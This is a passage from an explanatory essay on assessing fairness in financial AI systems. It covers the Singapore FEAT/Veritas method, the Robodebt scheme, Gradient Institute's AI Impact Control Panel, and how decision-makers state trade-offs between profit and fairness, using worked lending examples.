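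It also matters that the halves are chosen at random. Ordinary walk-in customers went looking for a loan, and they may differ from the people a bank targets in ways that affect repayment. Simply comparing the two groups would confuse those differences with the effect of the advertisement.

The table also shows that the campaign produced 540 extra loans that customers repaid, or nine for every extra default. For at-risk customers the ratio was only three to one. No calculation can determine whether either ratio is acceptable, and McCalman calls the ethical weighing of different harms and benefits an unsolved problem.

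All this takes a lot of work, and a large bank may run hundreds of models, so the third idea is to match the effort to the risk. A bank might exempt models that only inform research, give full assessments to its riskiest systems, and ask fewer questions about the rest. McCalman suggests rating systems by their complexity, their autonomy, the impact of their mistakes, and the number of people they affect.

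The weakness is that the bank has to rate the risk before it has analysed the harms in detail. An advertising campaign looks harmless if the worst outcome anyone considers is an unwanted email. A bank that rated it on that basis might never measure the defaults.

### Convenient claims and missing voices

Owners could also choose a definition of fairness because their system already meets it. The bank in the example could define a fair campaign as one that reaches at-risk customers at the same rate as everyone else. An assessor would confirm that the campaign met this definition, even though one in four of the extra loans to at-risk customers ended in default.

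The method partly protects against this. If a bank listed default as a harm but didn't measure it, the bank would have to explain why. In the sequence Li presents, owners also choose and justify their measures before they complete the analysis, which makes it harder to try several and keep the most flattering. This order helps less when the system is already running and its owners know how it performs.

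A tough assessor would also help, but it is unclear how independent the assessor would be. McCalman wants the assessment to fit into banks' existing checks on their models, and Li describes a self-assessment report that internal stakeholders give feedback on before any external reporting. An assessor employed by the bank could be independent of the team that built the system and still hesitate to tell senior managers that their idea of fairness is self-serving.

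McCalman relies on openness to deal with bad claims. If a bank shares parts of its assessment with affected people, ethics panels, regulators or the public, they can criticise its definition of fairness. They have much less to criticise if the bank never states one.

But he only hopes that banks will publish their assessments, and his case study shows why they might not. The team used synthetic and open data because an assessment reveals a system's objectives, priorities, performance and customer profiles. Competitors could exploit that information, and privacy law may protect some of it. A bank could avoid much of the problem by publishing only its claim, its measure and the result. For the imaginary campaign, the bank might report that it set a limit of five extra percentage points of default among at-risk customers and measured an increase of ten.

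Publication would still be most useful to people who are able to object. Someone who has just defaulted on a loan is poorly placed to dispute a bank's choice of fairness measure. The Gradient Institute white paper raises a similar worry about the right to opt out of automated decisions or to have personal data deleted. Such rights may increase inequality on their own, because many people lack the knowledge or resources to use them.

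Affected people would have more influence if they helped to write the claim. The white paper urges designers to consider their views, but the Singapore method leaves the claim to the owners. *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (2025) proposes a framework in which a team drawn from several disciplines and stakeholder groups sets the fairness claims, and software keeps gathering evidence for them, for example from automated tests. The paper illustrates the framework with a case in finance. Whether this approach gives customers a say depends on who joins the team, since the bank's other departments are stakeholders too.

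The method is also voluntary for financial firms, as Jamieson and Lai note. This may be a problem because, as McCalman said in his Data61 interview, companies and governments answer to targets for profit or savings, so it is hard to get them to give up either for fairness. Firms under heavy pressure to meet these targets therefore have less reason than others to adopt the method.

A fairness claim carries more weight if failing to meet it has consequences. *5. Fairness*, guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, also lets government agencies choose measures that fit their own definition of fairness. But it tells them to set measurable acceptance criteria and plan how to fix, intervene in or safely disengage a system that falls short.

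### Robodebt and the limits of accountability

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a hard case for anyone who wants accountable people to make the ethical choices, because such people approved it and kept it going. The white paper treats the scheme's income averaging mainly as a failure to estimate error, but even a perfect estimate would not have made the debts lawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow officials to calculate debts from averaged income, and that the proposal that went to cabinet the following year left the warning out.

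An analysis of harms and benefits would probably have exposed the danger, because anyone who asked which recipients would get false debt notices would soon have thought of casual workers, whose earnings vary from one fortnight to the next. Having officials state a fairness claim and an assessor check it might have achieved much less. Officials could have claimed that the scheme was fair because it applied the same formula to everyone, and an assessor could have confirmed that it did.

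Many recipients contested their debts. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish those rulings, and the department neither appealed them nor stopped the scheme. The government did not concede this point in the Federal Court until November 2019.

This is a serious problem for McCalman's reliance on openness. The objections to Robodebt were correct, but for more than two years they had little effect because they were out of public view and the tribunal could decide only the case in front of it. Senior officials were accountable on paper throughout, but that began to protect people only when a court could hold the government to a rule it had not written for itself.

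### The method after 2021

The consortium later extended the method to insurance and to the other FEAT principles. In February 2022 it released five white papers, including a revised fairness method and a checklist for firms developing AI systems (Mondo Visione, 2022). It also released an open-source toolkit. The first version covered only fairness, and the second added ethics, accountability and transparency, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0*. By the time of the second version, the consortium had 31 members.

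Gradient Institute's *Using harms and benefits to ground practical AI fairness assessments in finance*, a notice for a 2021 tutorial by McCalman and Steinberg, mentions that the method's developers had applied it to live systems at two large banks. iTnews Asia's *OCBC tweaks MAS-led Veritas project's open-source toolkit* reports that the bank OCBC modified the toolkit so its developers could run fairness checks faster and more often, and shared the changes. Faster checks help with McCalman's technical question, but the bank still has to decide what to check for. Using a toolkit also does not show that customers get fairer decisions.

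In November 2025 MAS proposed guidelines for all financial institutions on managing AI risks, and invited comments until the end of January 2026. Under the proposal, firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each one by its impact, complexity and how heavily they rely on it, much as McCalman suggested in 2021. Boards and senior managers would be responsible for overseeing the risks.

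## Helping decision-makers state their trade-offs

People who decide what is fair must also decide how much of one good thing to give up for another, and McCalman doubts that they can do this unaided. In his interview with CSIRO's Data61, he says humans are "not very good at writing down quantitative trade-offs" and calls this an elicitation challenge. For example, a manager may want a lending system to be both profitable and fair but not know how many dollars a percentage point of fairness is worth.

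In a 2018 article, McCalman first proposed giving this work to an "ethics engineer", who would ask a system's designers for its ethical requirements, convert them into a mathematical objective, and monitor how well the algorithm met that objective in use. He complained that this work usually fell to data scientists, if anyone did it at all. The article offers no method for getting the requirements from the designers. McCalman also later gave such decisions to system owners instead of designers. In Gradient Institute's white paper, he and his co-authors expected that balancing objectives with mathematical precision would require new ways to elicit preferences and explore possible outcomes.

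### Between the manager and the developer

Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *De-Risking Automated Decisions* how instructions go wrong inside an organisation. McCalman is not one of the five authors, but they thank him for feedback and for contributions to specific sections.

When a firm automates a decision, its managers stop instructing front-line staff and give an objective to developers instead. This creates "control gaps", where managers lose some of their power to direct what the organisation does. Managers may not be used to stating objectives precisely, and may know too little about AI to instruct developers well. The developers may know too little about the business to understand the instructions. For example, a marketing system told to maximise grocery sales might promote only unhealthy food, which the marketing manager probably never intended.

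Accountability can also be lost between managers and developers. Managers may try to pass it to developers, who see no reason to answer for goals they didn't set. Caetano and colleagues would normally assign responsibility to whoever has the power to delegate the decision to the system. They want developers to learn to turn ethical objectives into measures and explain their design choices in plain language. System owners should learn to define and balance those objectives, and a review committee should check the result. This in effect divides the ethics engineer's job among three parties and gives the ethical judgement to the owner.

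### The AI Impact Control Panel

Gradient Institute released software for such owners on 16 March 2022, the same day as the report and with support from the same funder, Minderoo Foundation. The announcement, *AI Impact Control Panel* (2022), presents it as a way to balance a system's objectives without being a machine learning expert. The README file in the *AI Impact Control Panel* repository explains what it needs and does:

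1. Engineers supply a set of candidates, the possible configurations of the system, with each one's score on every chosen measure. Candidates might use different models, different thresholds for approval, or different penalty weights on unfairness. One candidate can even be to leave the decision to people.
2. The owner compares the candidates' effects on screen and rules out any that are obviously unacceptable.
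3. The software asks guided questions about the remaining candidates. According to the announcement, these cover acceptable ranges for each measure, the relative importance of objectives, and which outcomes the owner would prefer. Each answer influences the next question, which keeps the number of questions down.
4. The software identifies the owner's preferred candidate and keeps a record of the questions and answers, so that the organisation can explain its choice later.

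The panel does not build models, choose objectives or measure performance. Its developers released it as alpha software, an early version whose functions were likely to change often and substantially. Gradient Institute lists it under its own name on GitHub. Neither the announcement nor the README lists individual developers, so they do not show what part McCalman, then the institute's chief practitioner, played.

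A few choices can replace a number that the owner could never have written down. For example, a hypothetical lender has four candidate models. Each model's gap is the difference between two groups in the share of creditworthy applicants it wrongly refuses.

| Model | Profit ($ million) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 8 |
| B | 9.6 | 4 |
| C | 9.4 | 5 |
| D | 8.5 | 1 |

Nobody who wants more profit and a smaller gap should choose C, because B is better on both. Suppose the owner prefers B to A and also prefers B to D. If the owner's priorities follow a simple linear rule, with *w* as the value in $ million of closing the gap by one point, those two answers put limits on *w*:

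value = profit − *w* × gap

B over A: 9.6 − 4*w* > 10.0 − 8*w*, so *w* > 0.10

B over D: 9.6 − 4*w* > 8.5 − *w*, so *w* < 0.37

The owner therefore values each point at between $100,000 and about $370,000. The software needs only enough information to choose among the candidates, and B has the highest value throughout this wide range, so no more questions are needed.

The owner can choose even sooner by setting limits that rule out some models. If the owner won't accept a gap above six points or a profit below $9 million, only B and C remain, and B is the better choice. If the maximum gap is three points and the minimum profit stays the same, no model qualifies, and the owner has to relax a limit or ask the engineers for another model.

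The engineers might still do well to look for another model, since questions about the first four would not reveal a better one. Gradient Institute's *Three habits to cultivate when converting ethical AI principles* suggests narrowing gaps by improving accuracy for the disadvantaged group. Better data might produce a fifth model with a profit of $10 million and a gap of three points, which would beat A, B and C outright.

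The choice of scores matters as much as the choice of candidates. Suppose A wrongly refuses 12% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 4% in the other. B could halve the gap by refusing 8% and 4%, or 12% and 8%. In the second case, the lender gives up $400,000 and neither group is treated better. An owner who sees only profit and the gap can't tell these cases apart, so the panel ought to show each group's rate as well.

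Even a well-informed owner may choose badly if their bonus depends on profit. Caetano and colleagues suggest measuring managers on how customers fare and describing the forgone profit as an "investment in fairness". The panel's record could also help, because it would show that a manager who chose A had seen and rejected B. But a company that fears a discrimination claim may not want such a record.

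### Courses and talks

The institute's courses teach both managers and developers. *Data Scientist Introduction to Ethical AI* (2021), a two-day online course, taught that designers control a system's ethical behaviour mainly through the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. Participants also practised measuring fairness, learned when predictions can't be used to answer questions about cause and effect, and discussed how to explain risks to the people accountable for a system. One participant concluded that data scientists should explain the choices to decision-makers instead of choosing the measures themselves.

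A later list of courses, Gradient Institute's *Understanding the ethical implications of AI in decision-making*, includes a one-day technical course on defining and measuring objectives. It also includes a three-hour governance course for executives on oversight and links with technical teams. Boards can take a one-hour version, which leaves little time to practise weighing trade-offs. The downloads on Gradient Institute's *Education & Resources* page are now mostly guides, templates and self-paced courses. They include a questionnaire for deciding how much control each use of AI needs.

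The course pages do not name McCalman as an instructor. His own teaching on the subject includes the 2021 tutorial on the Singapore method, which also covered what banks need to carry out an assessment, according to Gradient Institute.

There is little evidence that any of this works. The institute quotes satisfied participants and reports good feedback on an introductory session at the Australian Government's 2021 AI Summit. It has published no evaluation of whether the courses or the control panel change decisions or make them fairer. A basic test would be to give two groups of managers the same candidates, let only one group use the panel, and compare how consistently each group chose and how well it could explain its choice.

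### Inconsistent answers

Suppose the lender's owner prefers A to B, and D to A. The first preference implies that a point of gap is worth less than $100,000, and the second that it is worth more than about $214,000. No value of *w* fits both. The owner may have made a mistake, or may have a sensible view that the linear rule can't express, for example that any gap above two points is equally unacceptable. Someone with that view would choose D first, and otherwise the model that made the most money.

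Researchers often deal with inconsistency by treating some of it as chance. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, showed 837 Americans pairs of imaginary hiring models, twenty pairs each. Every pair came with a table of ten applicants, giving their race, their expertise, whether they were really hired, and what each model predicted. Participants simply picked the better model. From their choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each person put on seven measures, four of performance and three of fairness, using a standard formula:

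chance of choosing model 1 = exp(*U*₁)/[exp(*U*₁) + exp(*U*₂)]

Here *U* is a model's total score, the sum of its measures after each is multiplied by the person's weight for it. Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring model's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. The formula allows for occasional odd answers, but it assumes that the person's weights stay fixed. Twenty choices are also not much evidence for estimating seven weights, especially when some measures overlap.

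The weights may change. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) argues that if people's answers change unpredictably over time, a survey is an unreliable guide to their preferences, even if those preferences are stable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines choices about who should receive a kidney transplant. Some participants changed how they decided over time, in some cases by considering fewer factors. When participants' answers and decision processes were unstable, models trained on their choices made more errors as time passed. A lender that asked its questions once and stored the answer could have the same problem.

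Answers can also depend on how the options are described. Moving from A to B costs $400,000, or 4% of profit. If the worse-treated group includes 5,000 creditworthy applicants, and B narrows the gap by refusing fewer of them, B also prevents 200 wrongful refusals at a cost of $2,000 each. All three figures describe the same choice, but an owner might balk at $400,000 and approve $2,000 per refusal prevented. It would be sensible to show the owner all three and ask again a few weeks later.

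### Whose answers count

Even if the people responsible were each perfectly consistent, they would still disagree with one another. Yokota and Nakao sorted their participants into five clusters with different priorities. It is hard to say how common each cluster is in the wider population, because 89% of participants were White and 3% were African American, and the study's group fairness measures compared Black and White applicants.

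*I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), a study for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, gave people without AI expertise more control over the decision. In individual sessions about a credit-rating system, 26 participants chose which characteristics to protect, matched each with a fairness measure, and set the largest disparity they would accept. They wanted to protect far more characteristics than discrimination law covers. They chose different measures for different characteristics, and some preferred to design their own. The limits they set varied but were stricter than those experts usually use.

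One common expert standard allows a difference of up to ten percentage points between groups, and all four of the lender's models, including A, would meet it. The participants were not running a lender, so being strict had no downside for them, and 26 people can't represent the public. But the study shows a limitation of the control panel, which is used after someone else has chosen the measures. People affected by a system may object to the list of measures before they start weighing them.

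Combining people's answers requires another ethical decision. For example, two of a lender's three directors might value reducing the gap by one point at $50,000, while the third values it at $900,000. The first two want A and the third wants D. Averaging their values gives about $333,000 and selects B, which is every director's second choice. Using the median, $50,000, selects A. Either rule is defensible, but the third director would much prefer the average.

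### Harms without a price

Some harms seem wrong to trade off against other goals. In 2015, Google's photo app labelled two Black people as gorillas. Caetano and colleagues contrast this with mistaking a chair for a table, and suggest that the designers could have left out any label that matched a racist stereotype. Leaving out those labels is a better response than asking managers how much accuracy they would give up to make the insult rarer. The panel can include such limits if someone has thought to measure the harm, because owners can rule out candidates before they weigh the rest.

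Setting a limit still involves a trade-off. A lender that refuses to accept a gap above three points ends up with D instead of B, giving up $1.1 million to narrow the gap by three more points. The owner may think it indecent to put a price on equal treatment, and may be right, but the lender still can't spend that money on anything else. The owner may still keep the limit after learning what it costs.

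Numbers can also look more certain than they are. If the lender estimated B's gap from 500 creditworthy applicants in each group, with wrongful refusal rates of 8% and 4%, the usual margin of error would be about three points either way, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from one point to seven. Lenders also seldom find out whether someone they refused would have repaid, so even the count of wrongful refusals depends on guesswork. An elicited value of, say, $237,000 per point would be more precise than these estimates justify.

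McCalman and his co-authors anticipated much of this in the white paper. They accept that any formula only approximates what people really intend, and want human oversight that can detect where the approximation fails, though they admit this is hard to build. For the lender, oversight could mean checking whether B still wins when its scores shift within their margins of error, and repeating the questions as customers and circumstances change, but it can't settle which of the three directors' values should prevail.

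They advise decision-makers to consider not using AI where no reasonable formula exists. Caetano and colleagues turn this into a questionnaire with three critical questions: whether the organisation can measure how well the system meets its goal, whether the limits on its behaviour are well defined, and whether anyone could detect unintended side effects. It would be hard to measure how well a system for deciding when to remove children from their parents meets its goal. The lender could probably answer yes to all three questions if it approved a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and recorded how many repaid.
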